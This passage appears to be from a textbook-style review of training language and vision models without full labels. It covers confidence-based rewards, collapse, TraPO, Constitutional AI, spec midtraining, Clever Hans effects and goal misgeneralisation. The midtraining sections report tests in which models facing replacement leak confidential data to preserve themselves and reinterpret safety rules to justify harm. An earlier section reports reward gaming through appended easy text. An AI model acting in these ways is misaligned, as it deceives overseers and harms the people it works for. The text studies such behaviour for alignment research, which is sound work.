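Majority voting needs a final answer that a program can compare, which an essay or a piece of code does not have. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used the model's confidence in its own text instead. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary $V$. Their reward, self-certainty, measures how far these probabilities $p_i$ are from treating all tokens as equally likely. For an output of $n$ tokens, it is

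$$u = -\frac{1}{n\,|V|} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in V} \log\big(|V|\, p_i(j)\big).$$

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, rewarded low entropy, which is another way of saying that the model spreads its probability over few tokens:

$$r = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j \in V} p(j) \log p(j).$$

With a vocabulary of just two tokens and an output of one, the rewards would be:

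| Probabilities | Self-certainty | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | −0.69 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.61 | −0.06 |

Neither formula refers to correctness. Both methods assume that a model is more often right when it is more certain.

Zhao and colleagues trained on 7,500 mathematics problems without answers. Agarwal and colleagues trained on 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 coding prompts, also without answers. The last column below shows the same model's results when trained with an answer key or, for code, with tests that check the program.

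| Reward | Model | Test | Before | After | With a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | LiveCodeBench (code) | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Low entropy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of five mathematics tests | 24.9 | 42.9 | 43.9 |
| Low entropy | Eurus-2-7B | Average of two coding tests | 22.3 | 27.0 | 27.5 |
| Low entropy | Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 40.6 | 41.0 | 52.0 |

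The Qwen results look strong, but the Llama model learned a lot from the answer key and almost nothing from its own confidence. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the Llama model lacked the reasoning habits that rewarding confidence would have reinforced.

Some of the gains also have little to do with reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered only 0.2% of the school-level problems in GSM8K correctly, because it responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. After training on self-certainty, it answered 71.1% correctly. The model could not have learned that much arithmetic from 7,500 unanswered problems, so it must mostly have learned to produce a readable answer. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also reports very large gains for models that began near zero because they struggled to follow instructions.

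### Collapse

A model trained on its own confidence can raise its reward without improving its answers. Zhao and colleagues showed this by scoring outputs with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the trained model had learned to append a second, already solved problem to each answer. This easy text raised its score, but responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable when they updated the scorer along with the model.

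The entropy reward was more fragile in their tests. Qwen2.5-1.5B soon produced the same character whatever the prompt, and Qwen2.5-3B's performance peaked and then steadily declined. Agarwal and colleagues avoided a late decline by stopping each run according to its results on a validation set, which presumably requires some correct answers. The original recipe for self-certainty also made a 7-billion-parameter model collapse at the start of training, and Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample more answers per question.

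*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes collapse to a feedback loop. Once the majority answer is wrong, training makes the model more confident in it, which makes the next vote more lopsided. In the paper's unsupervised runs, Llama 3.1 8B collapsed within tens of training steps. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says there is still no formal framework for when majority-vote labels are reliable.

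### A small labelled set as an anchor

Yang and colleagues added a few questions with answers. Simply training on both kinds of question at once barely helped. With 1,000 labelled questions, a model averaged 39.4% on six mathematics tests, and 3,000 more questions with an entropy reward raised this to 40.0%. Their method, TraPO, is more selective about which unlabelled questions it uses:

1. In each epoch (a pass through the data), the model answers every question several times. For a labelled question, the pass rate is the share of answers that match the key. For an unlabelled one, it is the share that match the majority.
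2. The pass rates over successive epochs form the question's trajectory.
3. After a warm-up on labelled questions only, the method compares each unlabelled trajectory $P$ with the average trajectory $\bar{P}$ of the questions it already trusts:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_t P_t \bar{P}_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t P_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t \bar{P}_t^2}}.$$

4. It trains on the unlabelled questions with the highest similarity, and adds their trajectories to the trusted set.

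If the trusted average rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7, a question with the same trajectory has a similarity of 1, and one that falls from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3 has a similarity of 0.81. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using only mathematics questions.

| Training questions | Reward where there is no key | Six mathematics tests | Three science and general knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|
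| 45,000 without answers | Majority vote | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| 45,000 without answers | Self-certainty | 38.3 | 48.4 |
| 1,000 with answers | – | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 with, 3,000 without | Majority vote | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| 1,000 with, 3,000 without | TraPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 with, 12,000 without | TraPO | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 with answers | – | 45.5 | 57.3 |

Training with 1,000 answers gave better results on the mathematics tests than training on 45,000 questions without answers. TraPO with 4,000 answers matched training with all 45,000. In Yang and colleagues' own results, however, it scored lower than full training on AIME 2024 and AMC, so their claim that it won on every benchmark is too strong.

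Trajectories can also mislead, because the pass rate of an unlabelled question measures only agreement. A wrong answer whose share of the vote rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7 would still have a similarity of 1. The filter was nevertheless informative in practice, as the model's accuracy was over 40 points higher on the 10% of unlabelled questions that best matched the labelled ones than on the worst-matching 10%. These were mathematics questions, for which a growing consensus is often correct. The support company would need to check that the same holds for its replies, and 20 marks from unusually clear cases would be a poor basis for comparison.

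*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes a method that uses no labels. It treats an answer as correct only when agreement on it is strong, and marks some answers as wrong to narrow the search. This filters out answers with only weak majority support, but not wrong answers with strong support.

### Random rewards and contaminated benchmarks

In 2025, researchers reported that random or even incorrect rewards could raise some models' mathematics scores. Random rewards contain no information about which answer is right, so any gains from training on them must come from another part of the training procedure or from abilities the model already had. A higher score therefore doesn't by itself show that the model learned what to do from the reward.

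Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* examines an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 27.4% on MATH500 when training only encouraged it to spread its probabilities more widely. Agarwal and colleagues rewarded the opposite. If pushing a model in either direction helps, the direction can't be the whole explanation for the improvement.

One explanation is contamination, which Hase and colleagues could not rule out in their own tests. The questions may have been in the pretraining data, in which case almost any further training would help the model recall the answers. Critics pointed out that the surprising gains were mostly in Qwen2.5 models on well-known benchmarks such as MATH-500, AMC and AIME, and seldom appeared in Llama models. They generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data, and found that only accurate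 rewards improved performance on them.

Contamination probably doesn't explain everything. OLMo-2 is an open model whose training data anyone can inspect, and training it on self-certainty raised its MATH score from 30.2% to 37.2%, compared with 37.4% when training used the answer key. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* provides stronger evidence from a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on strictly decontaminated data. Reducing entropy on a single unlabelled example for about ten training steps improved the model's mathematics, logic and coding. But one example cannot teach much mathematics, so this result is better evidence that training elicited abilities the model already had than that it taught new ones.

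Comparing a self-generated reward with a random one on the same model is a useful control. When Zhao and colleagues compared the two on Qwen2.5-3B, random rewards severely damaged the model while self-certainty improved it, so the confidence signal contained useful information at least in that case.

### Beyond mathematics and code

Some gains extend to other subjects. Zhang et al. (2025, *Right Question Is Already Half the Answer*) raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, from 32.1% to 50.1% by rewarding consistency in the meaning of its answers. Yang and colleagues used TraPO to train a model on 1,000 labelled mathematics questions and 1,000 unlabelled questions from other fields. It averaged 56.9% on the three science and general knowledge tests, close to the 57.8% of a model trained on 2,000 labelled questions. *What If Consensus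 Lies?* also mentions an extension to questions about images. All these tasks have a correct answer that most experts would accept, and a capable model may already lean towards it.

Agarwal and colleagues tried a different kind of task, predicting from statements about a person's values whether that person would agree with a new statement. Qwen2.5-7B was right 65.9% of the time before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% after the three versions of entropy minimisation. They think the model's confidence reflected broad values from its pretraining data, which don't help predict what one individual cares about.

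## Written principles and ambiguous demonstrations

People who cannot label enough examples can often write down what they want. The sentence "a good reply is accurate, even if the writer sounds unsure" is enough to choose between the support company's two rules on all 294 disputed replies, none of which has been labelled. ICM needed only a one-line description of its goal, but chatbot developers now write long documents about how their models should behave, such as the Model Spec (OpenAI) and Claude's Constitution (Anthropic). The developers then need a way to make their models behave as the documents describe.

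### Constitutional AI

Researchers at Anthropic used written principles to produce training labels in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The usual way to make a chatbot harmless was to pay people to compare pairs of replies and pick the less harmful one. Bai and colleagues replaced these comparisons with a short list of principles, in two stages:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers requests designed to provoke harmful replies. The researchers prompt it to criticise each reply in the light of a principle and then to rewrite the reply. They fine-tune a model on the rewritten replies.
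2. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each request, and a judge model picks the one that fits a principle better. The researchers train a reward model on these choices, along with human comparisons of helpfulness, and use it to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning.

A written principle covers far more cases than a label on one reply, but its effect depends on how the judge applies it. Suppose the support company asks a judge to prefer accurate replies. If the judge cannot check the facts and treats a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, its labels on the disputed replies will still favour the confident ones.

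Even if the judge always chooses correctly, the chatbot trains on the judge's choices and not on the reasons for them. If all the chosen replies are both accurate and confident, the chatbot can learn either to be accurate or to sound confident.

### The cheese experiment

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of ambiguous demonstrations. In it, developers want a model to favour affordable things, but their only training data are conversations in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Those preferences would also fit a model that favours American things, or one with no wider value at all. Game-playing agents have learned the wrong goal from similarly ambiguous training, as a later section describes.

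Li and colleagues tried to fill the gap with midtraining, which is further training on ordinary documents after pretraining and before the model trains on demonstrations or rewards. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), midtraining seems to ease the move from general pretraining data to specialised subjects. The version for written principles goes as follows:

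1. Write a spec, a document that describes the intended behaviour and the reasons for it.
2. Generate a large, varied set of synthetic documents that discuss the spec.
3. Train the pretrained model on these documents.
4. Fine-tune it on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

The researchers wrote two specs that explained the same cheese preferences, one by affordability and the other by American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

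The copies generalised differently. On subjects the conversations never mentioned, such as art, transport and fashion, the copy with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items. The copy with the American documents gave more pro-American answers to questions about economic and cultural policy. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the intended values less strongly.

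The two support companies that share the same replies and marks but want different rules might likewise get different models by writing different documents.

### From cheese to company email

Li and colleagues also tested for a more worrying behaviour, agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes unethical actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data.

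The researchers wrote a spec about self-preservation. It covered how fear of termination can distort judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single chat exchanges, with no email account and no threat to discover, so the model had to generalise well beyond them.

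The table shows how often the models took a harmful action. The middle column is for models fine-tuned on replies that include written-out reasoning, a method based on an earlier technique, deliberative alignment.

| Model | Before either kind of training | Fine-tuning only | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5. On Qwen3, fine-tuning alone achieved most of the improvement.

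Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Models trained on the documents did better at every number of demonstrations. To match the other models, they needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations on Qwen2.5 and 10 to 60 times fewer on Qwen3, depending on whether the demonstrations included reasoning. But with enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment even without the documents. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of demonstrations needed, though a harder test could reveal a difference that this one missed.

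### Rules with and without reasons

Developers disagree about whether a spec should consist mostly of clear rules or of explanations that help a model judge new cases. Li and colleagues compared three specs that shared the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons behind them, and one added detailed subrules to match the length of the spec with reasons.

Both longer specs led to less misalignment than the bare rules. The spec with reasons did more than the one with subrules to prevent policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule in its reasoning to justify a harmful action. The rate of policy misuse on Qwen2.5 was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. On Qwen3 the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

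This is some evidence that explaining rules helps, but it comes from one kind of test. Adding subrules also helped, so part of the benefit of giving reasons may come from making the spec more detailed.

### Crews for trading ships

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a larger version of the cheese experiment, with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, so that pretraining would supply few ready-made associations. The midtraining documents, such as memos, incident reports and textbook chapters, describe clerks with one of two motives:

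- **Charter** clerks follow rules that never mention cost. A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, holds any required specialty and has made fewer than three voyages that week. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and further rules break ties.
- **Coin** clerks maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

In one demonstration, both motives lead to the same answer. A voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest has a skill of 5 and charges 40 coins to start, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for its specialty, for a total of 405. The next cheapest crew, Uvara, costs 510 and has a skill of only 2. Kest is both the cheapest of the five crews and the only one skilled enough, so we can't tell from the answer "Kest" which motive led to it. If Uvara had cost 300, the two motives would have led to different answers.

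After midtraining and general training in following instructions, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 8,192 demonstrations, then tested it on voyages where the motives lead to different choices of crew. The table gives the percentage of answers from GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, that named the Charter's crew, followed by the percentage that named the cheapest crew. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

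| Midtraining documents | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% favour the Charter | 2% favour profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 92 / 5 | 13 / 82 |
| Unrelated text | 37 / 55 | 77 / 9 | 5 / 92 |
| Coin | 5 / 92 | 38 / 46 | 0 / 62 |

When every demonstration was ambiguous, the documents largely determined the motive. But 164 demonstrations that favoured profit reduced the Charter model's rate from 90% to 13%, only 8 points above the rate for a model that had never seen a Charter document. Midtraining on about five times as many tokens raised the rate only from 13% to 17%. The Coin model's rate fell from 92% to 46%, but that model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter's. Baines and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they describe the preference as reversing in both directions.

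The paper gives the size of the conflicting data as 45,000 tokens in one place, 80,000 in another and 180,000 in an appendix. There are 164 demonstrations of 300 to 1,200 tokens each, so they should total between about 49,000 and 197,000 tokens. The lowest figure is therefore probably wrong, and the highest may count both passes that training made over the data. The 190 million tokens of midtraining are likewise four passes over 47.5 million tokens of documents. By any of the three figures, the documents contained more than 250 times as many tokens as the conflicting demonstrations.

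Only 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations contained any information about the motive, and profit was the only one of the two motives that fitted all 8,192. The result is therefore less strange than the ratio of tokens makes it look. If the 164 had been correct and the documents mistaken, developers would have wanted the model to change in this way. The collapse is a problem when the conflicting demonstrations are errors, as they could easily be in a large data set that many people or models helped to write.

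In another experiment, 80% of the demonstrations were ambiguous, 10% favoured the Charter and 10% favoured profit, and most of the benefit of midtraining disappeared. This result is harder to explain away, because the demonstrations were evenly balanced and the documents should have broken the tie.

### What the models could recite

Baines and colleagues asked two of the Charter models questions about the Charter in ordinary conversation. One had seen only ambiguous demonstrations and followed the Charter 90% of the time, while the other had seen the 164 conflicting ones and followed it 13% of the time. The two models did about equally well on a quiz about its clauses, and they recited its criteria and endorsed following rules over maximising profit at similar rates. An evaluator who only talked to the models could have missed the difference in how they assigned crews.

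The two models also responded differently to price. The Charter's crew usually cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest one. When the researchers raised this premium, the model with ambiguous demonstrations kept following the Charter, but the one with conflicting demonstrations followed it much less.

### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers cannot demonstrate every rule in a long spec, so they may hope that a model will learn the rest from documents. To test this, Baines and colleagues omitted two of the Charter's seven clauses from the demonstrations: the weekly limit on voyages and one of the tie-breakers. All the demonstrations now followed the Charter, even where it conflicted with maximising profit.

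The models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, even without Charter documents. On the two clauses missing from the demonstrations, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B.

Part of this gain came from worked examples inside the documents, such as a memo that works through a tie-break among four crews. When the researchers replaced these examples with descriptions of the practice, the gain shrank. In a related test with a 12-billion-parameter model and ambiguous demonstrations, Charter documents raised the rate of Charter choices from 22% to 65% with worked examples, but only to 37% without them. Worked examples resemble demonstrations, and developers can't write them for situations they haven't foreseen.

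In a second invented world, the researchers midtrained models on documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language with odd rules, and then demonstrated only four of eight rules. The largest model used the other four rules on 75% of test problems before the demonstrations and 50% after them. In a 12-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 48% to 9%. None of the demonstrations broke the other four rules, but code that never uses a feature also fits a language that lacks it. The absence of these rules from the demonstrations may therefore have counted as weak evidence against them.

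### Reinforcement learning in place of demonstrations

The same team replaced the demonstrations with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for naming the right crew on ambiguous voyages. They used a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 and added the weight changes from midtraining to the public chat model.

With ordinary demonstrations, the Charter documents had a moderate effect. The full results show 40% Charter choices against 20% for a control, although the main text reports a 34-point difference. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew.

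The Charter documents helped somewhat when the model reasoned before answering, though reinforcement learning slightly reduced the benefit. In its reasoning, the model often used Charter rules to narrow the options, and sometimes quoted phrases that had appeared only in the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

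One possible explanation is that the reward depends only on the answer, so any method that finds the right crew earns it. Models without Charter documents already leaned towards the cheapest crew on ambiguous data, which suggests that comparing prices is the more salient rule. Reinforcement learning may then have strengthened this tendency.

### Repeating the original experiments

Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment on six models, as closely as the published materials allowed. They wanted to separate two effects. Documents about American values might make a model more pro-American whatever it trains on next, or they might change what it learns from the cheese conversations. Only the second effect would show that the documents resolve the ambiguity in the conversations.

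Let $T$ be how strongly a model shows a value, and mark the presence of documents and cheese conversations with $D$ and $C$. The second effect is

$$\big[T(D, C) - T(C)\big] - \big[T(D) - T(\text{neither})\big].$$

Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are pro-American with neither kind of training, 45% with documents alone and 35% with conversations alone. If training on both gives 50%, the result is (50 − 35) − (45 − 30) = 0, because the documents add 15 points with or without the conversations. If training on both gives 65%, the result is 15 points, because the documents add 30 points with the conversations and 15 without them.

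Across the twelve combinations of six models and two values, the effect was clearly positive in six, marginal in one, and could have been zero in the other five. On Llama, the model from the original experiment, it was 16 points for American values and about −4 for affordability, which is within the margin of error. Each result comes from a single training run, and the team had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring. Still, the cheese result seems less dependable than the original experiment suggests, and some of it may have come from documents that shifted the model's values directly.

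The email experiment replicated better. Baines and colleagues tested the released models and got misalignment rates close to the published ones. On Qwen3, though, the rate was 10.7% with documents plus fine-tuning and 14.0% with fine-tuning alone, a smaller gap than in the original.

They then replaced some of the demonstrations with replies that violated the spec. With 2% replaced, misalignment on Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without the documents. With 20% replaced, it reached 67%, the same as before any of this training. Qwen3 returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the demonstrations were replaced.

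Li and colleagues reported a flatter curve, but their Qwen2.5 model in that experiment started at about 50% misalignment with no bad demonstrations, compared with 5% in their main result, so it had little room to get worse. The documents offer some protection against bad demonstrations, but less than the original experiment implied.

### Stories about other AI systems

Two AI companies have tried midtraining on models closer to their products. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, studies a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's earlier reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems face a temptation and behave well. They trained a second copy on documents in which the systems behave badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received the same training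 in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the copy with good-behaviour documents scored highest and the copy with bad-behaviour documents scored lowest, as expected. The difference shrank on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were less like the documents. On most chat tests, the copies with good and bad documents scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the copy with neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

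In one chat test, the bad-behaviour documents led to better behaviour than the good-behaviour documents. The OpenAI researchers have no firm explanation, but they suggest that either kind of document may make alignment more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour in later training.

### Traits for Gemini

Google DeepMind researchers Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda reported a more favourable result in June 2026. They listed positive traits for Gemini 3 Flash and generated two kinds of text: documents, such as blog posts and emails, about a world in which Gemini has these traits, and chats in which the assistant acts on them. The tests differed from the training chats in at least one important way. In one test, a simulated therapy client with delusions presses the model to agree with them. In another, an automated auditor tries to provoke a violation over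 five turns.

The chat training improved results on every alignment test, while the documents helped on most of them and often added to the effect of the chats. The researchers credit the chat training with making the traits robust, so the study is better evidence for demonstrations than for midtraining. The first midtrained models could list the traits better but did not reliably show them in conversation, a gap between knowledge and behaviour that also appeared in the shipping experiments.

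The team struggled with midtraining for weeks, and it often damaged the model's other abilities. They suspect it helped to start from a model that had not yet had chat training and to explain how to trade one trait off against another, but they did not test these choices separately.

They also produced ambiguous demonstrations by accident. To teach the model when to act independently, they generated examples in which it asked for clarification of unclear requests. Each example was reasonable, but together they also fitted the rule "always ask for clarification", and the model began to do so even when asked "What is 1+1?". The team then built a tool that uses a language model to look for patterns across a whole data set, since nobody would notice them by checking examples one at a time.

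### Why the results disagree

| Study | Content of the documents | Demonstrations of the wanted behaviour | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, email test | Principles and the reasons for them | Yes, in simple chats | Large on one model, smaller on the other |
| Baines and colleagues, shipping test | Rules and motives of AI clerks | Ambiguous, conflicting or incomplete | Large, small or moderate, respectively |
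| OpenAI | Stories of AI systems behaving well | None | Faded away from the training scenarios |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini acting on its traits | Yes, in single exchanges about difficult advice | Positive on most tests |

The studies probably differ most in the training that followed the documents. Li and colleagues and the Google DeepMind team used chats that demonstrated the same principles. OpenAI used mathematics and code, so the model had no demonstrations for the documents to clarify. OpenAI's result is therefore weak evidence against midtraining as a way to interpret demonstrations, and stronger evidence against the hope that documents alone will give a model good values that last.

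Reinforcement learning could be another cause, since it weakened the effect in the shipping test and was part of OpenAI's pipeline. But Baines and colleagues cite a study from Anthropic, *Teaching Claude why* (2026), in which the benefits of documents about a constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet varied the documents, the demonstrations and the reinforcement learning together in one experiment, so it's hard to tell how much each contributes.

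Another difference is that the Gemini documents describe the model itself, while the shipping documents describe clerks in an invented world. A model might not apply a clerk's rules to its own choices. Baines and colleagues partly tested this by reminding a model in its prompt that it was an AI dispatcher. The reminder made no significant difference, and only giving the model a full description of the Charter did. So the weak results, at least in that world, don't seem to come from the model failing to connect itself with the clerks.

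The support company could use both documents and extra marks, and the shipping experiments allow a rough comparison of the two. After midtraining on unrelated text, adding 164 demonstrations that favoured the Charter led GLM-4.5-Air to make the Charter choice 77% of the time and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 85% of the time. After midtraining on 190 million tokens of Charter documents, with only ambiguous demonstrations, the rates were 90% and 75%. A few correct marks on disputed replies may work about as well as a very large set of documents, and they cost much less to produce. Documents are most valuable for cases that no reviewer can mark, but midtraining also gave some of its weakest results on clauses that nobody demonstrated.

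## What learned representations turn out to encode

Talking to a model may not reveal what it has learned, as with the two Charter models, so researchers also examine the model directly. They trace which parts of an input drive its output, read its activations, or change those activations to see what happens. To judge what they find, they need a standard, such as a person's view of what matters in an image, a set of true labels, or an objective that they planted in the model.

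### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. In machine learning, a Clever Hans effect is a correct output that depends on an irrelevant feature of the input. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such effects in image models trained without task labels.

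These models turn an image $x$ into a representation $\Phi(x)$, a list of numbers. People then train a small classifier on the representations with whatever labels they have. The model's measure of how alike two images are is the dot product

$$y = \langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x') \rangle.$$

The BiLRP technique works backwards through a network and divides its similarity score for two images among pairs of patches, one from each image. This shows which parts of the images make the model treat them as similar, and a person can judge whether those parts are a sensible basis for the comparison.

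One test used PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. The data combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from an older collection with 535 from a newer one, 342 of which showed the disease. A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's representations was 88.6% accurate, averaged over the two classes. But it raised false alarms on 10 of the 25 negative test scans from the newer collection and on none of the 45 from the older one. The false alarm rate was therefore 40% on the newer collection but only 14% overall.

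BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar because both had writing on them. Kauffmann and colleagues think this explains the false alarms, since a model that relies on writing will struggle to tell apart scans within the newer collection. They didn't need to know which scan came from which collection to do this inspection.

Three general-purpose models had similar problems. CLIP learned to match images with captions, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned to match two altered copies of the same image. CLIP treated photographs of garbage trucks as alike partly because of a logo in the corner. In photographs of fish, all three models responded to the people in the picture rather than the fish. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on each model's representations, first on the original test images and then on images where the irrelevant feature no longer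 helps.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo added to every image | Fish | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained on class labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The losses are moderate, and the network with class labels also lost two points on the fish. But many users build on the same pretrained model, so each may inherit the flaw without knowing it.

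### How an easy feature crowds out others

SimCLR's training is contrastive. It makes two copies of each image by cropping, recolouring and blurring, then trains the network to give the two copies similar representations and copies of different images dissimilar ones. If $s(i,j)$ is the similarity between a copy $i$ and its partner $j$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s(i,j)/T}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s(i,k)/T}},$$

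where $k$ runs over all the other copies in the batch and $T$ is a constant. Suppose every photograph shows a different angler, and the angler alone is enough to give the right partner a similarity of 1 and everything else 0. With 254 wrong candidates and $T = 0.1$, the loss is already about 0.01. The network could encode the fish too, but training would hardly reward it for doing so.

Kauffmann and colleagues give this kind of explanation for SimCLR and Barlow Twins. A person in the centre of a picture usually survives cropping, and is enough to solve the matching task. They argue that CLIP amplifies writing and faces because these often help to match an image with its caption. They conclude that unsupervised Clever Hans effects come more from the training method than from the data. Their logo results partly support this, since SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck while CLIP relied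 on the logo. However, CLIP was also trained on different images, and the researchers did not retrain any model with different cropping, so the experiments don't fully separate the effects of data and training method.

### Fine detail in factory photographs

The same team studied anomaly detectors, which learn from photographs of faultless products and flag anything unusual. A simple detector, D2Neighbors, scores a photograph by its pixel-by-pixel distance from the most similar photographs in its training set. It achieved an F1 score of 0.92 on five product types (F1 combines missed defects and false alarms, and 1 is the best score). But the explanations showed that part of each anomaly score came from very fine pixel detail in the background.

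The researchers then replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a version that smooths them properly. This improved image quality, but D2Neighbors' F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had found that every detector it examined relied on irrelevant features in at least some cases, each in its own way.

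The repairs were simple. With a blurring step added before the detectors, D2Neighbors scored 0.93 and PatchCore 0.96 after the software change. In CLIP, the researchers removed the parts of an early layer that responded most strongly to text, which raised accuracy on the trucks with added logos from 80.5% to 85.0% without hurting accuracy on the original images. The repairs also tested the explanations, because removing a feature that the model did not use would have changed little.

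Somebody still had to decide that logos were irrelevant, because whether a feature matters depends on the task. CLIP's sensitivity to writing, for example, would be useful for sorting photographs of road signs.

### Comparing models with people

BiLRP requires a person to look at explanations one pair at a time. A more systematic approach is to ask people which images are alike and compare their answers with the model's. In an odd-one-out test, a person sees three images and picks the one that fits least. The model's choice is the image left over after pairing the two with the most similar representations. A model that responds only to the people in images might pair a trout with a shark because an angler poses beside each, leaving a second trout photographed alone as the odd one out.

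*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) used people's judgements of image similarity for training as well as testing. The researchers trained a teacher model to imitate these judgements, then fine-tuned pretrained vision models to match the teacher's representation of image similarity. They also collected a new set of judgements, Levels, that ranges from broad categories to fine distinctions. The fine-tuned models matched human judgements more closely, and the researchers report that the models also generalised better and were more robust to unfamiliar images.

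This success shows that a modest amount of feedback about similarity can improve a representation for tasks that nobody mentioned when collecting the feedback. It does not show that models find human categories unaided, since similarity judgements are a form of partial feedback. The method would be less useful for the X-rays, because most people cannot tell which scans are alike in the relevant ways.

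### The coin and the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong thing from correct rewards. CoinRun is a video game with automatically generated levels, in which the agent starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

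They call this goal misgeneralisation, and they distinguish it from an agent simply failing to cope with a new situation. To make the distinction exact, they compare two explanations of a stretch of behaviour $\tau$. One is that it comes from an agent pursuing some reward function:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\, \eta(R),$$

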